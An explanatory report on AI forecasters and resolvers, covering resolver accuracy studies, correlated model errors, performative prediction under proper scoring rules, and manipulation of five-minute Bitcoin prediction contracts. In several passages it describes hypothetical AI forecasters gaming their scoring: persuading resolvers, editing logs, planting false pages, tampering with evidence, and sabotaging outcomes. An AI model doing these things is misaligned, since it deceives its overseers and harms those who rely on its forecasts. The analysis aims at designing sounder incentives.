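When a question is loosely worded, a forecaster gains more from knowing the resolver's habits. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of AI betting, excluded a Kalshi market whose outcome depended on a ranking of AI models. The well-known rankings can disagree on the same day, so the exchange's choice of ranking determined the answer. On such a question, a forecaster would do better to study the exchange than the AI models. A forecaster that helps write the questions has even more opportunity to game them. If the electronics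 company lets its system predict "strong demand" for the thermostat, a generous resolver might accept almost any sales figure.

It may be hard to tell in advance which rules will lead to disputes. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, studied Polymarket, a betting market where holders of a digital token called UMA vote on disputed outcomes. They gave four AI models the rules of 549 disputed questions and 549 undisputed ones and asked which would lead to a dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mostly from events and conflicting reports, and that wording is not decisive.

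Their own results suggest that the wording does carry some information. GPT-4o was right only 40% of the time, far enough below chance that reversing its answers would have beaten every other model. One of the best-known disputes was over whether the word "suit" described what Volodymyr Zelensky wore to a NATO summit.

A forecaster who can influence the resolver can change the resolver's error rates. Suppose the system has stated a 90% chance that the thermostat will ship on time, and it ships late. If there is a 10% chance that the resolver wrongly rules "yes", the expected Brier score is 0.73. Raising that chance to 50% improves the expected score to 0.41. A forecaster that could secure any ruling it wanted would score best by stating 0% or 100% and then securing the matching ruling.

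An AI forecaster can influence the resolver by argument or by altering the evidence. AI forecasters often write out their reasons, and a resolver who reads them may adopt the forecaster's interpretation of an unclear rule. A forecaster can also edit a dispatch log or plant a false web page. In Christiano and colleagues' example, an AI system that chooses actions by how good the camera footage will look may tamper with the camera.

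### Questions written by AI

AI models now write many forecasting questions as well as answering them. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a method in which a model writes up to three questions from a news article, with criteria that specify the source, the date and the form of the answer. *AlphaBet* (2026) used this approach to train a comparison system on 52,183 questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed questions from newspaper articles, Llama-4-Maverick helped check and select them, and a small Qwen model judged whether each proposed answer matched the recorded one.

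Questions written from news articles after the event can give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues quote one from an earlier dataset, which asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, something hardly anyone would ask unless it had happened. They estimate that over 90% of the dataset consists of such overly specific questions, though they call this judgement subjective. They found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions. A forecaster trained on questions like these can improve its score by learning how the question writer chooses them, which doesn't help it predict the future.

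In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues avoided this problem by generating their questions before the events. In autumn 2025, AI agents with web access turned 2,500 news articles and company forecasts into 14,073 draft questions. Other agents graded each draft on its quality, its clarity and whether an AI agent could resolve it. After filtering and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained. Human forecasters then reviewed 149 of them and rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

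### How often are AI resolvers right?

Kota's experiment used three models, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, to settle 1,189 Kalshi questions that had closed since May 2025. For each question, all three models received the same web sources, up to ten, dated no later than the day after resolution. Each model returned "yes" or "no" and a confidence level. Kota counted Kalshi's ruling as correct, so accuracy means agreement with Kalshi.

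Each model was right between 81.24% and 82.42% of the time, while answering "no" to every question would have scored 59%. Weighting the models' votes by confidence raised accuracy to 83.43%, only 12 more correct answers than the best single model. A simple majority vote would have reached about 91% if the models' errors had been independent, but the models tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between the errors of any two models was between 0.53 and 0.69, and when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

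The weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions but only 66% of cryptocurrency questions and 58% of company questions. Some of the errors came from treating a lack of evidence as proof that nothing had happened. One question asked whether the S&P 500 share index would exceed 6,699.99 between March 2025 and the end of the year. All ten sources were forecasts published in 2023 and 2024, and all three models ruled "no", although the index had passed that level. A forecaster scored by such a resolver does better by lowering its forecasts for events that leave few traces online. If the resolver misses 20% of such events and never reports one that didn't happen, a forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely gets the best expected score by stating 48%.

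Kota also tried a version in which each model read the others' reasoning and could then change its answer. Accuracy was only about 76%, which Kota attributes to confident models talking others out of correct answers. The counts don't support this explanation, because only 88 of 3,567 individual answers changed, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. When all three models agreed before the debate, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% for unanimous answers in the run without debate. Most of the gap therefore existed before the models saw each other's arguments, and the experiment shows little about how easily a forecaster could persuade an AI resolver.

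Studies of Polymarket give a similar range. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o settled 1,660 questions and was right 89.3% of the time. A bot built by UMA was right only 75% of the time, partly because it often answered before the deadline. Answers that people submitted to UMA's system were right 98.2% of the time.

Disputed questions are a harder test. Wen and colleagues asked five models to settle 259 of them and compared the answers with UMA's final decisions. Agreement ranged from 71% for a search version of GPT-4o to 90% for DeepSeek V3.1. The true figures may be lower, because the researchers told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision but couldn't guarantee that they did. Paleka and colleagues found that even search engines' date filters let later information through. Agreement with a contested decision also doesn't show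 that the decision was right.

Bosse and colleagues had three copies of Gemini 3 Pro search the web and resolve each of the 1,499 questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 breaking ties when they disagreed. To check these rulings, a human expert independently and carefully resolved 100 random questions and found four errors. Two were wrong answers, and two were questions that the system should have annulled. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a range of 1.6% to 9.8%. This rate may not apply to questions a company writes for its own purposes, because the system had already discarded questions that an AI agent might struggle to resolve.

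Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes.

### When forecaster and resolver share errors

A poor forecaster can look excellent if it makes the same errors as the resolver. Suppose an AI resolver gets 10 out of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. A forecaster with perfect foresight, which states 0% or 100% on every question and is always right, gets an average Brier score of 0.10. A forecaster that also states only 0% or 100% but makes the same ten mistakes as the resolver gets a perfect 0. It would rank first on the leaderboard, and checking its forecasts against the resolver's rulings wouldn't reveal the mistakes.

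Models can share errors even when they come from different families. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more than others, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

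Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the truth. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underrated more accurate models because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is wrong. A developer who uses an older model to resolve a new forecaster's questions could therefore underestimate the improvement, or remove it by training on those scores.

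These questions had fixed answers, whereas in forecasting the resolver works after the event and can look up what the forecaster had to guess. The resolver therefore need not share the forecaster's ignorance of the future, but both may still misread the criteria in the same way, habitually answer "no" when a search finds nothing, or trust the same unreliable website.

In Bosse and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro was the main resolver and also the best forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. Errors that Gemini made both as forecaster and as resolver could have contributed to its lead, but probably not much. Suppose 2% of the rulings were wrong, and on every one of those questions Gemini gave the wrong answer a 90% chance and GPT-5 gave it 10%. This would give Gemini an advantage of 0.016, about the size of its actual lead, but such consistent and confident disagreement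 is implausible. Scoring both models only on questions that a person had resolved would test this directly.

### Remedies

The experiments by Kota, Wen and colleagues, and Bosse and colleagues measured the mistakes that resolvers make when nobody is trying to cause them. None tested a remedy against a forecaster trying to exploit it.

Resolution criteria that name a source leave less room for interpretation. However, anyone who wants to change the ruling can then target that source, and the criteria fail if it stops publishing. In Bosse and colleagues' sample, the human expert annulled three questions, all because data was unavailable. A government shutdown had halted one data series, and the sources named for the other two never published the required figures.

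The resolver also has to follow the rule. One question was whether the US transport department would list new road-safety grants on its website between October and December. With some prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 retrieved archived copies of the page from the right dates. Gemini 3 Pro looked at the current page, found an update date within the period and used that to resolve the question.

Hiding the forecast and its reasoning from the resolver prevents direct persuasion and takes little effort. It does not remove planted evidence or errors that the forecaster and resolver share, and if the forecast is public, a resolver searching the web may find it anyway. By contrast, UMA's bot deliberately compares its answers with current Polymarket prices as a quality check, according to Kota. This can catch mistakes, but it also gives traders a way to affect the ruling by moving the price. None of these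 studies compared resolvers who had seen the forecasts with resolvers who hadn't.

Resolvers are harder to keep independent when they have money at stake. Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock designed a market for this situation in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (2016). Each share pays the fraction of arbiters who report "yes", so traders openly bet on the reports instead of the event. With 20 arbiters, one dishonest report changes the payout on a one-dollar share by five cents, whereas under a majority rule a single vote could change it by the whole dollar.

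Freeman and colleagues analyze a market in which trading fees fund a reward for arbiters whose report matches that of a randomly chosen fellow arbiter. They derive conditions under which this reward outweighs what an arbiter could gain by lying to protect a bet. The other arbiters must report honestly, each arbiter's bets must be limited, and the question must be clear enough that honest arbiters expect to agree. The analysis allows for participants who try to profit from the ruling, but it is a mathematical result about incentives, not a test with AI forecasters. If the arbiters were AI models, paying them to agree would also reward them for making the same mistakes.

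**Separate models.** Using different companies' models for forecasting and resolving helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested AI judges on choosing the better of two responses to a prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers estimate how many independent judges a panel of n is worth as

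n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average error correlation. For these three judges the answer is 3/2.12, or about 1.4.

Leading models and small open ones shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. A mixed panel of 11 provided more independence, equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Choosing between responses is a different task from settling forecasts, though Kota's models had similar error correlations on real forecasting questions.

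**Escalation to people.** Kota proposes settling a question automatically only if all three models agree and their average confidence is above 0.91. These rulings were right 97.87% of the time but covered only 47% of the questions. Accuracy on new questions might differ, because Kota set the threshold at the median confidence of the same data. People would have to settle the other 626 questions, which would take about 136 hours at the average of 13 minutes per question that Bosse and colleagues' expert needed, even with AI assistance.

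Escalating only disagreements would miss most of the errors, though it would require less human review. The majority vote was wrong on 203 questions, and the models had been unanimous on 114 of them. A forecaster trying to get a false ruling accepted would try to make the models agree. Since all three read the same packet of sources, one planted page could mislead them all. Kota suggests a page that fooled only two of them would show up as a disagreement, but leaves the experiment for future work. Sending a random sample of unanimous rulings to people would give the organiser some chance of catching errors the models agree on.

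**Annulling unclear questions.** Annulment removes some bad rulings, but it also lets the resolver decide which questions count. Resolvers differ in how often they annul. In Bosse and colleagues' study, the three Gemini agents would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions on their own. Claude Opus 4.5, which saw only the disputed ones, annulled five, and the human expert annulled three of only 100. If a question is more likely to be annulled under one outcome than the other, the forecast with the best expected score differs from what the forecaster believes, as with the ceasefire question earlier.

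Appeals also create a problem if the forecaster can argue for annulment after seeing the ruling, because it will appeal only the questions it lost. Suppose half of those appeals succeed. A forecaster that believes an event is 70% likely does best by stating 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15), or about 82%, since half of the questions it loses will be annulled. The organiser can remove this advantage by having someone who has not seen the forecasts decide which questions to annul, and by refusing appeals from forecasters once the rulings are known.

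## When does a forecaster gain by changing the outcome?

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine built only to make accurate predictions. Its makers gradually realise that it could become more accurate by changing the world as well as by understanding it. The story describes three such effects. A forecast can fulfil itself, as when the machine announces that a share will rise and investors buy it, pushing the price up. Regular events are easier to predict, so the pursuit of accuracy favours whatever makes the world more predictable. And where forecasters compete, one can gain by arranging a surprise that the others don't foresee.

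A system that only outputs probabilities can affect an event through the people who read them. An AI agent that can also send messages, place orders or edit files can affect the event directly, even if nobody reads its forecast. In both cases, the proof that honest forecasts get the best expected score no longer applies.

### Acting on the event

A forecaster that can act on an event can change its probability p, and so reduce p(1 − p), the part of the expected Brier score that accurate forecasting can't remove. If the thermostat has a 50% chance of shipping on time, the system's lowest expected score is 0.25. If the system places a rush order that raises the chance to 90%, and forecasts 90%, its expected score falls to 0.09. To improve its score this much by forecasting alone, it would have to correct an error of 40 percentage points.

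Pushing the chance down to 10% gives the same expected Brier score, 0.09, even though the company would welcome the first intervention and object to the second. Sabotage is often easier, because a launch needs every part to arrive and cancelling one order can delay it.

The forecaster still has this incentive after it commits to a forecast. Once the system has stated 80%, its score is 0.6 better if the thermostat ships on time than if it doesn't, so each percentage point it adds to the chance of success improves its expected score by 0.006. A system that had stated 20% would gain the same amount from each point it took off that chance.

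Scores relative to other forecasters give more credit for being right when the others are wrong, so an agent can gain by causing an outcome that only it expects. Suppose everyone else gives the thermostat a 95% chance of shipping on time. An agent that makes sure it does and forecasts 99% gets a Metaculus Peer score of about 4, while one that secretly cancels the parts order and forecasts 1% gets about 299. Both would get the same plain Brier score.

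### Forecasts that pull the event towards themselves

A system that can only state a number may still gain by choosing the number for its effect. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives a simple model of this. An event has probability p if the forecast has no influence. Once the forecaster states r, the probability becomes

q = a·r + (1 − a)·p

Here a is the strength of the influence, from 0 (none) to 1 (the event becomes exactly as likely as the forecaster says). Suppose the thermostat's chance is 60% before any influence. Suppose also that the parts supplier reads the forecasts and gives priority to launches that look likely to succeed, which makes a = 0.4. A forecast of 60% would be accurate, because 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.6.

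It would not earn the best score, however. The expected Brier score is still the squared error plus the unavoidable part, but both now depend on r:

(r − q)² + q(1 − q)

Write d for the exaggeration, r − p. Then q = p + a·d and r − q = (1 − a)d. Substituting these and collecting terms gives

p(1 − p) − a(2p − 1)d + (1 − 2a)d²

With d = 0 this is the ordinary score for an honest forecast. When p is above 50%, the middle term makes a small exaggeration profitable. If a is below one half, the last term eventually outweighs it, and the expression is smallest at

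d = a(2p − 1) / (2 − 4a)

With p = 0.6 and a = 0.4, that is 0.08/0.4 = 0.2. The best report is therefore 80%, and the real probability rises to 68%. The forecaster's expected score improves only slightly, from 0.24 to 0.232, but anyone who relies on the forecast overestimates the thermostat's chances by 12 percentage points.

The distortion grows quickly with the strength of the influence, as the same formula shows for an event that starts at 60%:

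| Influence (a) | Best report | Real probability after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 60.1% |
| 0.2 | 63.3% | 60.7% |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.3% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% |

When a is about 0.44 or higher, the best report is 100%. For events that start below 50%, the forecaster exaggerates downwards, so in both cases it pushes the event's probability away from 50%.

Other forecasts make the outcome they predict less likely. Chan gives the example of a predicted landslide that keeps the favourite's supporters at home. In this second model, a forecast of r pulls the probability towards 50%, with a weight of 4(r − 0.5)², so extreme forecasts have the largest effect. Suppose the favourite would win with probability 90% if nobody had seen a forecast. A public forecast of 90% cuts the real chance to 64%. A forecast of about 78% would match the chance that results from publishing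 it, but the best expected Brier score comes from stating about 70%, which leaves the favourite with a chance of about 83%. The forecaster gains by understating the favourite's chance because a less extreme forecast keeps the election more predictable.

Changing the scoring rule does not solve the problem. Chan proves that in both models, under every strictly proper rule of the symmetric kind studied in the paper, stating p can be the forecaster's best choice only when p is 0%, 50% or 100%. This holds even if audits penalise misreporting.

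### When no forecast is accurate

To describe how the real probability responds to any report, let f(r) be the probability of the event after the forecaster reports r. A report r is a fixed point if f(r) = r, meaning that it is still correct after people have reacted to it. In Chan's first model, p is the only fixed point as long as a < 1.

If people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast, there is always at least one fixed point, where the real probability equals the stated one. This is because a forecast of 0% cannot be too high and a forecast of 100% cannot be too low, so the two probabilities must match somewhere in that range. If reactions change abruptly, there may be no fixed point. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) gives an example that fits a disease outbreak. A large outbreak has an 80% chance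 if officials do nothing and a 25% chance if they intervene, and they intervene whenever the forecast is above 50%. The real chance is therefore 25% after any forecast above 50% and 80% after any other forecast, so no forecast can be correct.

The best report for a forecaster in this position is still exactly 50% under the Brier score. It scores 0.25 whatever happens, and every other report has a worse expected score. The officials see a forecast of 50% and do nothing, so the outbreak has an 80% chance.

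### Why the best report is rarely a fixed point

Even where a fixed point exists, a proper scoring rule generally does not lead the forecaster to it, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

Their argument uses a standard description of proper scoring rules. Suppose higher scores are better, and let G(r) be the expected score for stating r when r is accurate. For the Brier score with its sign reversed, G(r) = −r(1 − r). Under any smooth proper rule, a forecaster who states r when the real probability is q expects

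G(r) + G′(r)(q − r)

where G′ is the slope of G. Now let the real probability respond to the report, so that q = f(r). At the best report (unless it is 0% or 100%) a small change in r makes no difference to the expected score. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r − f(r) = f′(r) × G′(r) / G″(r)

On the left is the error in the best report. On the right, f′(r) is the forecaster's influence, meaning how far the real probability moves for each small change in the report, and G″(r) is the curvature of G. For the Brier score the equation simplifies to

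r − f(r) = f′(r) × (r − ½)

In Chan's example this gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, the 12-point error found above.

The error vanishes only if the forecaster has no influence at that point, or if the best report is where G is flat, which for the Brier score is 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such a coincidence has probability zero when f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions. They also prove that no strictly proper rule avoids the problem. For any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0% and 100%, the world can react in a way that dampens the forecaster's influence and leaves no other fixed point, yet still makes another report score better.

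The reason is that small misreports add little to the penalty for inaccuracy. In Chan's example, exaggerating by one percentage point adds about 0.00004 to the expected Brier score through inaccuracy but subtracts about 0.0008 by making the event more predictable. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, whereas the benefit is roughly proportional to it, so some exaggeration always improves the expected score. No strictly proper rule can remove the benefit by giving accurate forecasts the same expected score at every probability, because strict properness requires G to curve upwards.

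### How large can the error be?

The equation for the Brier score also limits the error. No report is more than 50 percentage points from 50%, so the error is at most half the influence. If changing the forecast by ten points never moves the real probability by more than one, the best report is at most five points from the real probability. Its distance from the fixed point is at most L / (2(1 − L)), where L < 1 is the greatest influence at any report, which gives about 5.6 points in this example.

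In simulations with two outcomes and influence of constant strength, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the worst cases reach these bounds for any influence up to 0.5. At 0.5, with a fixed point just above 50%, the highest-scoring report is 100%, while the real probability is only about 75%. Beyond 0.5 the largest error shrinks, because an almost fully self-fulfilling forecast comes true whatever the forecaster reports.

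By the same equation, the error under the logarithmic score is at most about 0.22 times the influence, less than half the limit for the Brier score. In Chan's example, the best report under the logarithmic score would be about 73%, and the real probability would be 65%.

With only two outcomes, a specially designed rule can make the error as small as one likes. The error depends on the ratio of G′ to G″, and an exponential function keeps that ratio constant. Let G(r) = e^(Kr)/K, for some large number K. The forecaster then receives

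If the event happens: e^(Kr) × (1/K + 1 − r)

If it doesn't: e^(Kr) × (1/K − r)

The error in the best report is now the influence divided by K. With K = 40, Chan's forecaster would state 61.7% when the real probability is 60.7%.

The exponential rule produces this accuracy, but its penalty for an error varies enormously with the event's probability. With K = 40, it penalizes a small error about an event at 67% nearly 800 times as heavily as the same error about an event at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that an AI model trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%, while a human expert would need prizes ranging from cents to millions of dollars. They prove that every rule with a similar guarantee has this defect. The exponential rule also gives the forecaster a stake in whether the event happens, since accurate forecasts of likely events score far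 higher than accurate forecasts of unlikely ones.

With three or more outcomes, such as the thermostat shipping early, on time or late, even an impractical rule of this kind doesn't exist. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strength of influence, there is a level of error that no proper scoring rule can exclude, and that when the influence is weak, this level is at least proportional to it.

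Forecasts over three outcomes can be drawn as points in a triangle, with contour lines joining the points where accurate forecasts would earn the same expected score, as on a map of a hill. The forecaster gains by moving the real probabilities uphill, and people may react in a way that lets it do this by shifting its report sideways, along a contour. The penalty for a sideways shift is large only where the contour bends sharply. But some contours must cross much of the triangle, and a long contour cannot bend sharply along its whole length. With two outcomes, the forecasts lie on a line, so there is no sideways direction to exploit.

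Oesterheld and colleagues estimated the size of the problem by simulating 1,000 random patterns of influence over five outcomes, with forecasts scored by the Brier score. In the 948 runs that remained after they stopped 52 for taking too long, the average distance between the best report and the real probabilities was 0.10, about the same as overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The middle half of the cases lay between 0.04 and 0.14. The best report was on average 0.15 from the fixed point.

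Stronger influence was only weakly correlated with larger errors (0.31). The position of the fixed point mattered more. These figures come from randomly generated worlds in which forecasts often have considerable influence, so they don't show how often real forecasts would be this far off. They also depend on the forecaster knowing exactly how people will react and making full use of it, which trained models may not do.

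### Accurate forecasts that do harm

Some training objectives lead a forecaster to a fixed point, where the forecast matches the outcome that follows from it. Such a forecast is accurate but can still make things worse, because the match places no limit on how bad the outcome is. Stuart Armstrong made this point in a 2019 essay, *Self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad*.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the choice between fixed points with a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the system states r, the probability of a run is

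f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

The accurate forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Both 10% and 90% have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so a forecaster limited to accurate forecasts would be indifferent between a bank that will probably survive and one that will probably collapse.

Without that restriction the result is worse. Under the Brier score, the best-scoring report is that a run is certain, which raises the real chance of a run to 94.6% and gives an expected score of 0.054. Under the logarithmic score, the best-scoring report is about 97%, which produces a run about 94% of the time. In both cases the system could have published an accurate forecast of 10% and left the bank reasonably safe.

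A system can also reach a harmful fixed point without looking for one. The essay *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a hypothetical forecaster that checks its forecasts for consistency. It works out what would happen if its first forecast were published, replaces the forecast with that result, and repeats this until the forecast stops changing. It can do this without a concept of itself, as long as its model of the world treats its forecasts as events like any others.

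The procedure is harmless in Chan's first model, where the forecasts start at 80%, move to 68%, 63.2% and 61.3%, and settle at 60%. In the bank example, the outcome depends on the starting point. A first guess of 59% falls to 10% and one of 61% rises to 90%, so a two-point difference in the first guess can determine whether the bank is likely to survive. In the outbreak example, the forecasts alternate between 80% and 25% forever.

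Sometimes the less accurate forecast is the better one to publish. Sempere and Lawsen note that different forecasts of an Ebola epidemic may prompt different responses, and so different death tolls. An alarming forecast will look badly wrong afterwards if it prompts an effective campaign, while a calmer forecast that matches the eventual toll may have led to more deaths. Boeken and colleagues point out that a correct forecast in medicine can also do harm by prompting the wrong action. If doctors withhold a demanding treatment from patients for whom a system predicts a poor outcome, those patients may do badly because they weren't treated. The system's record would then look excellent, and nobody would learn that the treatment might have worked.

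### Paying for forecasts without paying for sabotage

If the people who commission a forecast know which outcome they want, they can build that preference into the payment. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, study payments that never reward forecasters for making things worse. They note that with ordinary payments, a betting market on a terrorist attack may reward terrorism, and an in-house market on a product launch may reward sabotage.

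The thermostat shows how such a payment can work. Suppose the company pays its forecaster 1 minus the Brier score, so that an honest forecaster expects 1 − p(1 − p). If the chance of shipping on time is 60%, it expects 0.76, and it could raise this to 1 by making sure that the thermostat is late. Now add a bonus of 1 if the thermostat ships on time. The bonus does not depend on the stated probability, so it leaves the incentive for honesty alone. The expected payment becomes

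1 − p(1 − p) + p = 1 + p²

The expected payment always rises with p. Sabotage would now reduce it from 1.36 to 1, while raising the chance of success to 90% would increase it to 1.81. The bonus also deters sabotage after the forecaster has committed to a number, because even a forecaster who has stated 0% does no better if the launch fails. A bonus smaller than 1 would leave some forecasters with a reason to interfere.

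Shi and colleagues characterise all the proper scoring rules with this property and show that, with n forecasters, a mechanism that removes every incentive for harm can cost on the order of n times as much as one that doesn't. A company that wanted only information could divide a fixed prize among its forecasters, but to protect against sabotage it must ensure that each of them has enough to lose. Shi and colleagues find a similar result when forecasters can take only certain actions or when the payer's preferences are uncertain.

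The expense matters less for an AI system in training, whose reward is a number rather than money. But a bonus for success gives the system a reason to succeed by any available means, including shipping unsafe thermostats or adding a false entry to the dispatch log. The method also requires someone to decide which outcome is desirable, which is easy for a product launch but much harder for an election or a change in interest rates.

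### Removing the reward for predictability

Another approach is to stop giving forecasters higher scores for events that are easy to predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) starts with a proof that ordinary scoring rules cannot do this. If accurate forecasts score better on some events than on others, a forecaster can gain by misreporting when people react to the forecast in certain ways. This is true even when the questions are conditional (what would happen if officials intervened, and what would happen if they didn't) and an accurate answer is sure to exist.

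Their alternative is to score only the error, (r − q)², and leave out the unavoidable part, q(1 − q). Nobody can observe q directly, but the organiser can estimate the error from several events that share the same probability. If a fraction m of n such events happen, the score is

(m − r)² − m(1 − m) / (n − 1)

A lower score is better. The subtraction corrects for luck in the observed fraction, and the result is right on average when n is at least two. If the system gives each of ten similar shipments an 80% chance of arriving on time and seven do, the score is 0.01 − 0.21/9, or about −0.013. The expected score is never negative, although an individual score can be. In Chan's example, a forecaster would expect a score of 0 for stating 60% and 0.0144 for stating 80%, so it would no longer gain by exaggerating.

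This score gives every fixed point the same expected score. In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all have an expected score of 0. The forecaster would no longer have a reason to announce that a run was certain, but it would also have no reason to choose the forecast that kept the bank safe.

The score also does not remove every reason to act on events. A forecaster who knows the true probability gains nothing by changing it, but most forecasters are uncertain, and they can still gain from sabotage whenever controlling an event is easier than learning about it. Suppose an agent thinks the chance of punctual delivery is equally likely to be 30% or 70%. Its best forecast is 50%, with an expected error of 0.04. If it can arrange for all the shipments to be late, it can forecast 0% and expect no error.

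The method also needs repeated events. Ten similar shipments may be enough for an estimate, but a new thermostat launches only once, and the formula divides by zero when n = 1.

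## What do real betting markets show about attempts to move the settlement?

Some betting markets settle the same question hundreds of times a day and record every trade, so researchers can check whether people interfere with an outcome when they would profit from it. The most detailed evidence comes from *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), a study of short-term bets on the price of Bitcoin.

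### A bet that lasts five minutes

On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price after five minutes is at least as high as it was at the start, and nothing otherwise. A new round begins every five minutes. The price comes from Chainlink, a service that combines data from many exchanges. Until August 2026, the contract compared a single price reading at the start with one at the end.

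Anyone can buy or sell Bitcoin, so anyone who holds the contract can affect how it settles. Suppose Bitcoin is slightly below its starting price with seconds to go, and "up" shares cost 8 cents. A trader buys 10,000 of them for $800, then buys enough Bitcoin to try to push the price above where it started. If that works, the shares pay $10,000. If it works one time in three, they pay about $3,300 on average, which leaves about $2,500 after the price of the shares to cover the cost of moving Bitcoin.

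Pushing Bitcoin's price on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, can be enough to move the settlement, because traders quickly close price gaps between exchanges. In the median cycle, people trade $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance and only about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket. The smaller market could still move the larger one because the trader has to outweigh the rest of Binance for only a few seconds, and Bitcoin's price typically moves by less than 0.07% in five minutes.

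### Telling a push from news or hedging

Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance in the eight weeks after the launch with 100 days in 2025, before Polymarket offered contracts of this kind. Net order flow, the gap between buying and selling, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of a cycle relative to the rest of the cycle.

News can also cause bursts of trading, but these should not cluster in the last ten seconds of a bet or in bets that are still close. In about 6% of cycles, Polymarket's price was between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end. The jump in order flow was about 3.9 times as large in these close cycles as in the others. Price changes caused by news should also last. After the launch, about a tenth of the final price move reversed within ten seconds, and in the close cycles about a quarter did. There was no such reversal in the 2025 data. Most of the movement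 lasted, so the reversal is evidence only that some of the trading was not based on news.

The researchers then labelled a cycle "manipulated" if its final burst was at least 16 times the typical ten-second flow in the same cycle. The label did not depend on the outcome or Polymarket's price, and it applied to 1,613 cycles, a tenth of the total. In normal cycles, a side with at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the end lost 1% of the time. When a burst went against such a side, that side lost in about 104 of 304 cycles (34%).

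Those figures are weaker evidence of motive than they seem, because a wave of selling lowers the price whatever the sellers' reasons. Honest selling on that scale would have overturned some favourites too. The figures do show that a few seconds of trading often decided the ruling.

The main innocent explanation is hedging. A market maker, a trader who always stands ready to buy and sell, may have sold many "up" shares and buy Bitcoin to limit the possible loss, which could push the price over the line by accident. But when one side is nearly certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price barely changes the value of the shares, so a market maker has almost nothing to hedge. Bursts still overturned a third of those cycles. Market makers' exposure also built up steadily during the cycle, while the Bitcoin buying came in the last seconds, so the timing doesn't fit hedging either. Hedging may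 still contribute in the close cycles, where the shares remain sensitive to the price.

### Who gained and who lost

Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could work out the profit of every wallet (blockchain account). They counted a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five manipulated cycles and made at least $2,000 on them in total. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. Together they gained $8.2 million in the manipulated cycles over eight weeks. Market makers lost $0.6 million and everyone else lost $7.6 million.

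The study identified these wallets by their profits, without observing intent. The Binance records give each trade's size and direction but not the trader, so they can't show whether the wallets' owners made the pushes. Choosing wallets by profit also guarantees that the group comes out ahead, and the group will include lucky traders. In normal cycles the same wallets roughly broke even, which suggests that most of their owners had no general skill at predicting Bitcoin. The $8.2 million excludes fees and any losses the manipulators took on their Bitcoin trades.

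### Longer contracts and averaged prices

The study includes a mathematical model which predicts that manipulation fades as contracts get longer. In the model, each order to buy or sell Bitcoin moves the price by one step, and a final push can change the ruling only if buys and sells have nearly cancelled out. Some orders come from informed traders, who always trade towards Bitcoin's true value, so the two sides become less and less likely to cancel. If a fraction π of orders is informed, the chance of an exact balance after n orders (for even n) is

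C(n, n/2) × ((1 − π²)/4)^(n/2)

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to arrange equal numbers of buys and sells. With 30% of orders informed, the chance is 46% after two orders, 15% after ten and 3.5% after thirty.

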